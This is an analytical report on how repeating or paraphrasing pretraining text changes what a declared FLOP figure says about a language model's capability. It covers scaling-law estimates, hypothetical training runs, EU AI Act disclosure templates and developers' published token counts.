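Paraphrasing stays closer to the original text. A model rewrites each document in new words, so the resulting text contains mostly old information. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* estimates the value of paraphrased tokens the same way it does for repeated tokens, by solving a fitted law for the token value η that reproduces each run's loss. A model with 1.7 billion parameters rewrote each document up to 16 times, for example as questions and answers or as a table. Models of 14 to 600 million parameters then trained for one pass on a mixture of originals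 and paraphrases.

The study calls both paraphrases and repeats derived tokens. As with repeats, the gain from paraphrases has a ceiling of k times the corpus:

k = K × (U/N)^(−1.52) × N^(−1.30)

The natural logarithm of K is 30.50. The table applies the two fitted laws to models with 20 unique tokens per parameter and three derived tokens for every original one, which gives the same total as four epochs (own arithmetic).

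| Parameters | Value of a paraphrased token | Value of a repeated token |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 100 million | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| 600 million | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 0.01 | 0.42 |

Most of the apparent advantage of paraphrasing for small models comes from their smaller corpora. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, the smallest model has 280 million unique tokens and the 600-million-parameter model has 12 billion. The formula multiplies out to k proportional to U^(−1.52) × N^0.22, so with a fixed corpus a larger model gains slightly more from paraphrases. For the model sizes in the study, the two methods break even at a corpus of roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens (own arithmetic), about a thousandth of a frontier corpus.

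The study recommends paraphrasing for models of up to 600 million parameters with little data, but its error estimates do not support a recommendation that broad. At 20 unique tokens per parameter, paraphrasing was significantly better only for models below about 50 million parameters, and repetition was significantly better above about 190 million. For the 600-million-parameter model, the estimates for the two methods overlap on small corpora, and repetition is clearly better above 8 tokens per parameter. These estimates also come from inverting a fitted law, a method that Chai and Xiong found unreliable for repeats. They did not test paraphrases against measured one-epoch runs.

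Earlier work cited in the study is more favourable. Maini and colleagues (2024) found that rephrasing web documents made pretraining about three times faster, and Kang and colleagues (2025) reported a speed-up of five to ten times when about 30% of the text was rephrased. However, training faster is not the same as making scarce text go further, and some of the speed-up may come from turning messy web pages into cleaner prose.

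The study also excludes the compute used to generate the paraphrases from training compute, because developers can generate them separately from the training run. Generating a token takes the paraphrasing model one forward pass, or about 3.4 × 10^9 FLOP. Training the 14-million-parameter model on that token takes 8.4 × 10^7 FLOP. Generating the text therefore takes about 40 times as much compute as training on it for this model, where paraphrasing works best, and about the same amount for the 600-million-parameter model (own arithmetic).

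### Unique or repeated

Suppose a third developer, C, has the same 5 trillion tokens as run B but writes three paraphrases of every document instead of repeating the corpus. Its model also has 1 trillion parameters and processes 20 trillion tokens, so training takes the same 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. If C counts distinct strings, it can truthfully declare one epoch over 20 trillion unique tokens, the same as run A, which used only fresh text. Removing exact and near copies would leave most of the paraphrases, and catching more of them would require comparing documents by meaning.

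C could instead count each document and its paraphrases as one text processed four times. This would be more cautious but could still overstate the model. Under the fitted laws, a paraphrase is worth much less than a repeat when the corpus exceeds a few billion tokens. For a model as large as C's, a paraphrase is worth almost nothing under these laws, but that result is extrapolated to a model more than 1,600 times larger than any in the study.

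The cautious count could also understate the model, because the paraphrasing model may add facts or explanations from its own training text. If C's paraphrasing model had learned from a much larger corpus than C's, some of that corpus would reach the new model without appearing in either count. Text that a teacher model generates without a prompt is even harder to classify, because it has no source document to count as repeated.

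The missing compute also depends on the size of the model that writes the text. Writing C's 15 trillion paraphrased tokens with a model of 1.7 billion parameters would add about 0.04% to the declared FLOP, while using a model of 1 trillion parameters would add about 25% (own arithmetic).

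## How far repetition shifts a capability estimate

Runs A and B from the opening example each train a 1-trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion total tokens, so both developers declare 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. A third developer can declare the same figure for run S, which makes sixteen passes over 1.25 trillion unique tokens. The table applies two of the published laws to the three runs. All forecasts for these runs are this report's own calculations from the published constants.

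| | Run A | Run B | Run S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique tokens | 20 trillion | 5 trillion | 1.25 trillion |
| Epochs | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Effective data under the 2023 law, discounting only tokens | 20 trillion | 18.6 trillion | 13.1 trillion |
| Compute for the same loss on fresh text, with N unchanged (FLOP) | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 0.8 × 10^26 |
| Extra epochs per unique token per parameter (z) | 0 | 0.6 | 12 |
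| Excess loss over run A under the 2026 z law (bits per byte) | 0 | 0.012 | 0.29 |

Under the 2023 scaling law of Muennighoff and colleagues, run S learns as much as a model of the same size would from one pass over 13.1 trillion fresh tokens, which would take 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP. A reader who takes the declared compute at face value overstates the useful compute of run S by about half and that of run B by about 8%.

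Under the z law of Chai and Xiong, run B's model needs 0.012 more bits than run A's to predict each byte of new text, and run S's needs 0.29 more. At four bytes per token, these differences are about 0.03 and 0.8 nats per token. Run A's predicted loss is 1.88 nats per token.

At four epochs, both laws predict that the loss barely changes. The 2023 law predicts an increase of less than 0.001 nats, and the z law predicts an increase of 0.03 nats, or less than 2%. At sixteen epochs, the 2023 law predicts an increase of 0.005 nats and the z law 0.8 nats.

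The laws give different estimates because they treat heavy repetition differently. With compute and model size fixed, z equals R(R − 1) divided by total tokens per parameter, so going from four epochs to sixteen multiplies z by 20. The 2023 discount on total tokens grows only fivefold, from 7% to 34%. The z law can also give a run a lower estimate than a single pass over its unique tokens, which the 2023 law can't.

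Small runs with similar ratios support the z law here. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, a 252-million-parameter model made four passes over 1 billion tokens, and its loss was 0.012 bits per byte higher than that of the same model trained on 4 billion fresh tokens (own arithmetic). A 1-billion-parameter model made sixteen passes over the same corpus, and its loss ended 0.019 bits per byte higher than after one pass. Their main grid has 15 runs with z above 11.3 that can be compared with a single pass over the same unique tokens, and all 15 ended worse than that single pass.

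If run S behaved like those runs, its model would be weaker than one trained with 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a sixteenth of the declared figure. But those runs had no weight decay. With strong weight decay, Kim and colleagues got their best result from sixteen epochs at almost the same ratio of unique tokens to parameters. The same declaration and token counts could therefore come from a badly overfitted model or a reasonable one.

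### Why a small loss gap can be a large compute gap

A loss increase of 1% or 2% sounds negligible, but most of a model's loss is the floor E, which no amount of compute removes. The curve that Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted to their runs without repeats has the form

L = E + K × C^(−γ)

where K and γ are constants. Only the distance above the floor, L − E, depends on compute, and the compute that corresponds to a given loss is

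C = (K/(L − E))^(1/γ)

With their γ of about 0.32, the exponent 1/γ is about 3, so raising L − E by 1% is equivalent to losing about 3% of the compute. Their most damaged run lost the equivalent of a third of its compute, but its loss was only 13.5% further above the floor than the curve (own arithmetic).

The same conversion fails for a frontier run. If the fitted curve held at 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, the loss would be 0.004 nats above the floor. Run B's excess of 0.03 nats would make that distance about ten times as large, and the formula would put run B's effective compute below a thousandth of its declared compute. A curve fitted to six models of up to 344 million parameters can't support that estimate.

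Under the refitted one-pass law of Besiroglu and colleagues, run A's loss is about 0.06 nats above the floor. The law also gives a smaller γ of about 0.18 when the developer splits compute optimally, so a 1% change in L − E corresponds to a change of nearly 6% in compute. Under this law, the 2023 forecast for run B is equivalent to losing 7% of the compute and the z law's forecast to losing about 90%, although the two forecasts differ by only 0.03 nats.

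The 90% figure is not credible either. In the z law, the penalty depends only on ratios between epochs, tokens and parameters, so at the same ratios it is as large for a trillion parameters as for 100 million. But the benefit of more text shrinks with scale. Going from 1 billion to 4 billion fresh tokens lowered the loss of the 252-million-parameter model by 0.24 nats, while going from 5 trillion to 20 trillion should lower run A's by about 0.02. Taken literally, the two laws together imply that run B would have done better if it had stopped after one epoch, but none of the small runs with similar ratios behaved that way.

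A better method is to apply the measured token value η to run B. In Chai and Xiong's grid, η at four epochs was at least about 0.5 for runs with up to 20 total tokens per parameter, and 0.72 for the 252-million-parameter model. If η for run B is between 0.5 and 0.72, its effective data is 12.5 to 15.8 trillion tokens, equivalent to 0.75 to 0.95 × 10^26 FLOP.

The 2023 law also gives lower figures when applied in full, because its other discount treats a trillion parameters as too many for 5 trillion unique tokens. This reduces run B to 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP and run S to 0.3 × 10^26. The version fitted with a discount on tokens alone gives almost the same results. The 0.8 × 10^26 for run S in the first table is therefore too high.

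| Method | Run B (10^26 FLOP) | Run S (10^26 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Declared | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2023 law, discounting only tokens | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 2023 law, both discounts | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Measured token values, no weight decay | 0.75–0.95 | Below 0.08 |
| July 2026 law | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The last row comes from *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, whose law reduces the value of repeats as the corpus grows. For run B, the law caps the total gain from repetition at a third of the corpus, regardless of the number of epochs. Its estimate is the outlier at four epochs and depends almost entirely on extrapolating a trend from models of at most 600 million parameters.

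### Extrapolating from small models

The 2026 laws are mostly based on models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, and laws that fit those models almost equally well can give very different estimates for a model with a trillion parameters.

The clearest example comes from Lovelace and colleagues, whose law with one constant predicts a penalty of 0.014 nats for run B and 0.28 for run S. Their law with four constants, which fits the small runs better, predicts 0.40 nats for run B and 19 for run S. A penalty of 19 nats is impossible in practice, since guessing uniformly among the 32,000 tokens in their vocabulary gives a loss of 10.4.

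This happens because the four-constant law raises the number of unique tokens to the power 0.64. Multiplying both parameters and unique tokens by 1,000 keeps their ratio the same but raises the predicted penalty about thirtyfold. For runs with strong weight decay, the fitted exponent is slightly above 1 and the penalty barely changes with scale. That fit predicts a penalty of 0.0005 nats for run B, about 800 times less, and 0.04 nats for run S. Lovelace and colleagues say they cannot confirm their exponents at frontier scale.

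Much shorter extrapolations can also be inaccurate. Chai and Xiong fitted several formulas to models of up to 511 million parameters and used them to predict the losses of models with 1 billion and 2 billion parameters. The formula with the best overall fit, which gave epochs and model size separate exponents, was off by an average of 0.114 bits per byte. A simpler formula based on z was off by an average of 0.031, which is still more than twice the excess loss the z law predicts for run B.

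The effect of model size on the penalty is uncertain. In Chai and Xiong's main grid, the penalty at a given z does not depend on model size. In their separate runs on mixed text, it is proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.46. If that trend held up to a trillion parameters, the penalty at a given z would be about 34 times smaller than for the largest model in those runs (own arithmetic).

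The largest direct test suggests that the z law overstates the penalty for big models. At 8.7 billion parameters, the 2023 team measured a 0.5% rise in loss after four epochs, which is about 0.012 nats, while the z law predicts about 0.03. Chai and Xiong count this result as consistent with theirs, which is fair for the order of magnitude.

All these laws also come from dense models, in which every token passes through every weight. For a mixture-of-experts model, it isn't clear whether the laws should use the active or the total weights. The total may be right if the penalty reflects how much text the weights can memorise, since inactive weights store information too. The active count may be better if the penalty reflects how many weights each token adjusts. If run B's model had 1 trillion active weights and 8 trillion in total, z would be 0.6 with the active count and 4.8 with the total,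 and the predicted excess loss would be 0.012 and 0.11 bits per byte respectively. The published experiments don't settle which prediction is closer.

### What task scores add

The 2023 experiments allow a rough conversion from epochs to compute without a fitted loss curve. All three model sizes used about 20 total tokens per parameter, as did runs A, B and S. The one-epoch runs scored 20.9, 22.1 and 26.2 using about 0.9, 2.1 and 9.3 × 10^21 FLOP.

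The largest model scored 26.8 after four epochs, so its declaration would not have misled anyone about its performance on these tasks. After 14 epochs it scored 22.4, about the same as the 4.2-billion-parameter model scored after one epoch with less than a quarter of the compute. After 44 epochs it scored 18.3, below the smallest model, which had used a tenth of the compute.

These comparisons are noisy. By the same method, the largest model's odd score of 24.3 at three epochs would mean that half its compute was wasted, although it did better at four and five. The method can't reliably detect errors smaller than about a factor of two. The fourfold gap at 14 epochs is larger than that and close to the estimate for run S from the full 2023 law.

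Lovelace and colleagues' runs show a similar pattern. With 250 million unique tokens and 5 × 10^18 FLOP, a model of 280 million parameters trained for 12 epochs had an average task loss of 1.52 bits per byte, compared with 1.45 for a model of 700 million parameters trained for five epochs. The run with the lowest perplexity also had the lowest task loss in all three of their comparisons. But in two of them, the runs ranked second and third by perplexity swapped places on task loss, so small differences in perplexity did not predict task results.

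Models with the same average score can also differ in particular skills. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of a model's English training text with Python code, and its average score on language tasks did not fall. A developer short of English text could add code instead of repeating the English, and the model might program much better than one trained on repeated English. None of these repetition studies measured abilities such as carrying out cyberattacks, so they give no direct evidence of how repetition affects the capabilities that regulators care about most.

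### Compared with a year of progress

Algorithmic progress shifts a capability estimate in the opposite direction from repetition, because better methods let a given amount of compute produce a stronger model each year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. The rate since 2023 may be different.

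If run B's useful compute is 0.75 × 10^26 FLOP, its declaration overstates it by a factor of 1.6, which offsets about five months of algorithmic progress at the central rate. The 2023 law's smallest discount offsets less than one month. For run S, a fourfold overstatement offsets 16 months and a sixteenfold one offsets 32 months. Across the estimated range of rates, the fourfold overstatement offsets 10 to 28 months.

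According to Epoch AI, the compute developers use for pretraining has grown four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, Run B's 1.6-fold error equals about four months of growth, and a fourfold error equals nearly a year.

Epoch AI points out that regulators could handle progress in pretraining methods by updating their thresholds periodically. This would work less well for repetition, because developers repeat text to different degrees at any given time. A threshold adjusted to the industry average would still be wrong for a developer with much more or less text than usual.

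Post-training can have a much larger effect for the same number of operations. In one example from Epoch AI's post, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through feedback on its own answers. This used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining and raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%. If four epochs waste a fifth of a run's compute, the scores should change far less.

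### When repetition becomes a major correction

For runs with about 20 total tokens per parameter, the evidence supports treating up to two epochs as equivalent to fresh text. In Chai and Xiong's grid, a second epoch reduced effective data by at most 7% compared with fresh text.

At three to five epochs, repetition requires only a minor correction. Most of the evidence suggests that compute is overstated by somewhere between nothing and about 1.7 times, and task scores show no clear loss. Ignoring repetition causes an error equivalent to a few months of progress. The July 2026 law would put the overstatement at threefold at four epochs, but that law is the least reliable at this scale.

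From six to nine epochs, the size of the correction for repetition depends on training settings that a declaration doesn't normally include. Beyond about ten epochs, the correction is large unless the developer used strong regularisation, and by sixteen the declared compute could be four or more times too high as a guide to capability.

These boundaries, like the half-value point, depend on the amount of text per parameter. Eight epochs could require a minor correction for a small model trained on a very large corpus, but a major one for a large model with little training text.

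## What developers and regulators report about repeated tokens

A reader needs the epoch count and the number of unique tokens to correct a compute figure for repetition. Some developers of open models publish both, but the companies that build the most capable closed models publish neither. EU rules don't include a field for an epoch count.

### How often developers repeat text

Repetition is likely to become more common, because compute is growing faster than the supply of text. Pretraining compute grows four- to fivefold a year. A developer who divides that growth between parameters and tokens to minimise loss would raise both by about the same factor, so the token count would at least double every year (own arithmetic), while the amount people write does not. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the world had about 300 trillion tokens of public human-written text fit for training, with a range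 of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and that developers would be using all of it between 2026 and 2032. The token estimate already includes an allowance for the value of training on text for several epochs, so the number of distinct tokens is smaller.

Developers also repeat some text because it is better than the rest. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 has a table of how often the model processed each part of its corpus.

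| Source | Tokens in corpus | Share of training mix | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (filtered web pages) | 410 billion | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 (linked web pages) | 19 billion | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3% | 3.4 |

The run processed 300 billion tokens from a corpus of 499 billion, an average of 0.6 epochs, yet nearly a fifth of the tokens it processed were repeats (own arithmetic). A reader who knew only the average would conclude that no tokens were repeated.

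Galactica's 4.25 epochs in 2022 were unusual because the developers repeated the whole corpus. Some recent open models do something similar. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes two mixture-of-experts models, the larger with 20 billion parameters. The developers trained both for four epochs on about 570 billion unique tokens of filtered web text, and they report the unique tokens, the epochs and the total of 2.28 trillion tokens separately. They chose this design because they had found earlier that repeating good text can work better than one pass over a larger corpus of lower average quality. The larger model has about 28 unique tokens per parameter, so training for four epochs probably did little harm to its performance.

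In a later stage, the Loopie models trained on a pool of 1.26 trillion tokens, including 197 billion from a synthetic version of the web collection. If those tokens are rewritten web pages, as the dataset's name suggests, the models had probably already processed some of the originals four times.

*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), the technical report on a model called Soofi S, is more detailed. The developers give the raw token count, the number of epochs and the total for every dataset, and they contrast this with the common practice of giving one aggregate count. They call the total "effective tokens", which is confusing because effective data in the 2023 law means the total after a discount for repetition, and Soofi's total has no such discount.

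The Soofi report also shows that planned and actual counts can differ. The developers budgeted about 29.5 trillion tokens over three phases, but the model processed about 26.7 trillion, according to the training schedule. The second phase ran slightly over its budget of 6.3 trillion, so the other two phases together must have fallen about 13% short (own arithmetic). If the shortfall was spread evenly, the model made about 1.7 passes over a dataset listed at two epochs in the first phase.

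Developers now also plan for repetition when they choose their data. *Olmix* (2026), a framework for deciding how much of each source goes into a training mix, includes a constraint on repetition. In one set of experiments with 1-billion-parameter models, the team set the constraint to 4, presumably to allow up to four passes over any source.

### Token counts with two meanings

Many reports give a single token count, which could mean either the size of the corpus or the amount of text processed. *Olmo 3* describes selecting about 6 trillion tokens from a pool of 9 trillion, using a method that gives more weight to better documents. Its table's token column covers everything the model trained on, while the document column counts each document once.

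For web pages, the pool has 8.14 trillion tokens in 9.67 billion documents, or about 840 tokens each. The final mix has 4.51 trillion tokens in 3.15 billion documents, or about 1,430 each. Either the selected documents were longer or the model processed many of them more than once. If the average length had stayed the same, each document would have appeared 1.7 times on average (own arithmetic). A 150-billion-token version that the team used for experiments has the same ratio of tokens to documents. If the team drew that version at random, it would contain few repeats, so longer documents are probably the main reason, though the table alone can't confirm this.

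Some readers treat counts of processed tokens as corpus sizes. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) converts the 5.93 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's pretraining into 23.7 terabytes of data, at 4 bytes per token. It also converts the 8 trillion tokens from the first training stage of SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, into 32 terabytes. Both figures count a passage twice if the model processed it twice. The paper gives a count of unique tokens for SmolLM3's post-training, 37.5 billion, but uses the number of tokens processed for pretraining.

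The word "unique" can also mislead. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes how NVIDIA's developers used a language model to expand their supply of unique high-quality tokens. They applied five rewriting prompts to pages from 110 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, which produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. They also translated foreign-language pages into English and rewrote the best translations with four prompts. These tokens are unique as strings, but many are paraphrases or translations of text that may also be in the corpus. After training had begun, the developers filtered the translated data again and removed about 10.6% of its tokens, so the dataset they released is smaller than the one they started training on.

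### What EU rules ask about tokens

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, to document how they trained them. *Annex XI* to the act lists the required details, including the number of parameters, the number of data points, the computational resources, the training time, and curation methods such as cleaning and filtering. The list doesn't mention epochs or deduplication, although a developer could report both under "other relevant details related to the training".

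The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to estimate training compute. They are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. They use the formula 6ND for large dense language models. In the guidelines, a "full pass" means one forward and one backward pass through the network, not one pass over the corpus.

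In a worked example, the Commission counts every epoch when it estimates the compute of an unnamed language model. The model has 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on 61 billion tokens for 164 epochs, or about 10 trillion training tokens in total, which gives about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. A single pass would have taken about 9.5 × 10^20 FLOP (own arithmetic).

The difference matters because the Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP. One pass would have put this model at 1% of the threshold, and 164 passes put it above. Under the 2023 scaling law, repeating the text could never match more than about 1 trillion fresh tokens, a tenth of the count in the formula. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for capability, and a model above the threshold does not count as general-purpose if it can't perform a wide range of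 tasks. The Commission describes the models on its list, including this one, as widely used, so heavy repetition also happens outside research papers.

Developers may use any estimation method if they judge the result accurate to within 30%. For run B in the earlier example, a declaration of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP could stand for 14 to 26 trillion processed tokens. Dividing by the 5 trillion unique tokens gives 2.8 to 5.2 epochs (own arithmetic). This range is narrow enough to distinguish four epochs from one, but not from three or five.

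The guidelines cover paraphrased text better than repeated text. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. To check a model against that threshold, a developer must count the compute used to generate any synthetic training data that isn't publicly accessible, including samples it discarded. The developer of run C, which trained on paraphrases, would have to add the compute used to write them. The compute used to train a teacher model for distillation doesn't count, so the student's total would exclude the compute used to train an ensemble like the one Kim and colleagues built.

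*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani) provides a form that developers can use to meet the documentation requirements, and the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, can request it. For the AI Office, developers state the number of parameters, the size of the training data and the FLOP to at least two significant figures. The form has no field for epochs, but its sample description of a training process mentions "a single epoch" of pretraining and 10 epochs of post-training. A developer could omit these details and still complete the form. The field on data curation gives cleaning, normalisation and augmentation as examples, but not deduplication.

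The AI Office could sometimes calculate the number of epochs itself. The form's placeholder values, which don't describe a real model, are 7.3 × 10^10 parameters, 1.5 × 10^13 tokens and 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Dividing the FLOP by six times the parameters gives 55 trillion processed tokens, or about 3.7 epochs (own arithmetic). This works only if the developer counted each token in its data once. The form asks for the number of data points without specifying whether to count repeats. A developer who counted every pass would enter 55 trillion, and the calculation would give one epoch.

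National authorities would receive much rougher figures: a range for the parameters, one significant figure for the data and an order of magnitude for the FLOP. With the same sample values, they could infer any number of epochs from less than one to about 17 (own arithmetic).

The public gets the least detail. Developers must publish a summary of their training content using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). For text, they choose one of three size ranges: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Size is measured after pre-processing and before training, so it should not include repeats from epochs or duplicates removed during pre-processing. Run A, with 20 trillion unique tokens, would fall in the top range. Run B, with 5 trillion, and run S, with 1.25 trillion,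 would both fall in the middle range, although run S could be far weaker. The template has no question about epochs or deduplication. The Commission chose broad ranges partly to protect trade secrets about how developers curate data and train models.

### What developers have filed

In July 2026, Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* compared 11 models. Six were in the top range for text and five in the middle one. The top range included xAI's Grok 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and the much smaller SmolLM3.

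SmolLM3 is another model whose range can depend on how its developers count tokens. They report 8 trillion tokens for the first stage of training and 3.2 trillion for later stages, or 11.2 trillion in total. If more than 1.2 trillion of those were repeats, the model was trained on less than 10 trillion unique tokens, which would put it in the middle range.

A developer can volunteer a more precise figure. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the open Apertus 1.5 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, gives the amount of text as 17 trillion tokens. It mentions deduplication but gives no epoch count. For the larger model, one pass over that text would take about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, below the 10^25 threshold for presumed systemic risk. Two passes would take about 1.4 × 10^25, above the threshold (own arithmetic).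 The summary is consistent with one pass or two, although a developer whose model crosses the threshold has to notify the Commission separately.

The institute also left out the prediction target for about one token in 50 to stop the models memorising long passages. The models therefore processed about 340 billion of the 17 trillion tokens without learning to predict them (own arithmetic).

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is less specific. It puts the model's text in the top range and lists deduplication among the steps applied to public datasets, without naming a method or threshold. It doesn't mention epochs. OpenAI also trained the model on synthetic data from its own general-purpose models, including GPT-5.6, and used specialised internal and third-party models to generate more for subjects and languages where training data is scarce. The summary doesn't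 give amounts for any of this synthetic data. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*, for a model released nine months earlier, reports the same text range, so the filings don't show whether the corpus grew in between.

How often closed frontier developers repeat their training text is mostly unknown. They may repeat only their best sources, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, train on everything for several epochs, or avoid repetition by generating new text. Public filings are consistent with all three.

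Other developers' filings are no more helpful. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, lists 80 published summaries and 46 models for which the lab's researchers believe a required summary is missing. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that most developers name Common Crawl as a source without saying which version they used. Knowing how many snapshots they used would give a rough idea of how many duplicates they had to remove. According to AIAL's *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic's summaries describe its training data mostly at a high level, and Common Crawl is the only dataset they describe individually.

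US rules add little information about repeated tokens. A 2023 executive order directed developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's Training Data Transparency Act requires a high-level summary of training datasets, but developers may give the number of data points as a range. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic gave only broad descriptions.

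### Epoch AI's public record

In its public database of AI models, Epoch AI counts every pass over the training data in its compute estimates and records the dataset's size in a separate field. The entries for runs A and B would therefore differ in dataset size. Since the database also records parameters, a reader could work out that run B made four passes.

The staff don't always need an epoch count to estimate compute. For the original Transformer, the 2017 translation model whose design most language models follow, they multiplied 25,000 tokens per batch by 300,000 training steps to get 7.5 billion processed tokens. This calculation doesn't use the size of the dataset, so a reader would need that from another source to find the number of epochs.

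The database's error margins also limit what a reader can infer about repetition. Epoch AI labels each entry Confident, Likely or Speculative, meaning the true value should be within a factor of 3, 10 or 31 of the estimate, respectively, with 90% probability. One label covers compute, parameters and dataset size, and reflects the least certain of them. An error of a factor of 3 in any of these could make a single epoch look like three. This is a problem mainly for closed models, because there is little room for error when a developer reports all three figures directly. Epoch AI's compute estimate for GPT-4 relies on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time, which can't be used to work out how many times the model processed its text.

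## Which token figures a declaration would need

Stating unique tokens, epoch counts and deduplication rules would give developers more work and reveal more about their data, so a regulator needs a reason to ask for them. A good argument for leaving declarations as they are is that a FLOP figure already gives an upper limit on capability for text of a given quality, if the reader assumes that every token was unique. Repetition can only put a model below that limit.

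Chai and Xiong found no mix of fresh and repeated text that measurably beat fresh text alone at equal compute. The ceiling holds even if a reader doesn't know the number of parameters, because they can assume the split between parameters and tokens that gives the lowest loss.

A ceiling is enough for a threshold that only selects models for closer examination. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues argue that regulators should treat such a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", because compute doesn't show precisely how harmful a model may be. Run B (four passes over 5 trillion tokens) and run S (sixteen passes over 1.25 trillion) are both declared at 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Under such a threshold, they may get an evaluation they don't need, but repeating text doesn't let a strong model avoid evaluation.

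The argument is weaker if the regulator can examine only a fixed number of models, because a heavily repeated run can then take the place of a stronger one. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, recommends using thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, partly because regulators have limited capacity. Run S would rank above a model trained with 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP on fresh text, although the second model is probably much better.

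### How well the ceiling holds

The condition "of a given quality" matters a great deal. Fang's team found that ten epochs on the best tenth of a web corpus gave better task scores than one epoch on all of it, for the same FLOP. In *InfoLaw*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sorted 3.7 trillion tokens of web text into six buckets by quality. In their fitted law, a token is worth about 60% less in each bucket than in the one above (own arithmetic).

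They used the law to choose a training mix for a model with 2.5 billion parameters. Half the tokens came from the top 5% of the text and nearly all the rest from the next 15%. At their standard corpus size, that is about ten passes over the first group and just over three over the second (own arithmetic). This mix gave a lower loss than the other mixes they trained at that size. A ceiling based on ordinary web text would therefore be too low for a developer with better text, and knowing the epoch count wouldn't correct it.

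A developer can gain only so much by repeating only its best text. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, repeated the top 1% of a web corpus (26 million tokens) alongside the rest. After 30 billion training tokens, the lowest loss on high-quality text was 2.80, compared with 2.33 when a looser filter kept about the top 10%.

The ceiling also applies only to average performance, and a model can be unusually good at one subject. Li and colleagues found that repeating mathematics text improved a model's mathematics more than training on fresh web text instead. The same amount of fresh mathematics text would presumably have helped even more, but a reader can't tell from a FLOP figure alone how much mathematics text the model processed.

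Sedova's team found that developers can repeat scarce text far more often if they mix it with plenty of fresh text. They trained more than 2,000 models of 101 to 805 million parameters. In one experiment, they mixed only 50 million tokens of German with abundant English. The best share of German was 9.5% for a model with 101 million parameters and 1.9% for one with 539 million. Both shares come to about 20 passes over the German text (own arithmetic), compared with the usual advice of four for a whole corpus. They attribute this to the fresh English, which limits overfitting. They also tested mathematics, scientific papers and Wikipedia, but not the kinds of dangerous skills that worry regulators. Even so, a regulator concerned about one narrow skill can't rely on a ceiling on the average number of passes over the whole corpus.

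Methods that get more from scarce text, such as strong regularisation and ensembles, bring a run on repeated tokens closer to the ceiling but not above it, as long as the declaration includes all the compute. The five-model ensemble that Kim's team built from 200 million tokens took enough compute to train a 1-billion-parameter model on about 20 billion fresh tokens (own arithmetic).

A ceiling based only on a model's own compute can be too low if the model was trained by distillation or on synthetic data, because another model has already done part of the computation. Epoch AI's post gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the compute. A ceiling based on DistilBERT's compute alone would have been far too low. The post also notes that generating synthetic text for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter of the model's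 pretraining compute budget.

For a fixed threshold, the objection to extra token figures mostly holds. The ceiling fails when a developer has better text, concentrates on one subject or borrows from another model, and an overall epoch count reveals none of these. Regulators who only want a filter would gain more from counting the missing compute.

### Comparisons and forecasts

A ceiling is a poor basis for comparing rivals. Suppose two governments each train a copy of run B and exchange compute figures. Each can estimate from its own token counts that its run was worth 0.75 to 0.95 × 10^26 FLOP of training on fresh text, but knows only that the other declared 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Both would conclude that their rival leads by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6 (own arithmetic), and both might speed up in response. If both had trained run S, each could believe that the other was at least four times ahead.

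Courts and agencies may also want a central estimate. Pistillo et al. suggest that compute could serve as evidence of whether harm was foreseeable in a liability case, or of a threat to national security. Using the ceiling for these purposes would disadvantage a developer with little text, whose model is weaker than one would expect from its FLOP.

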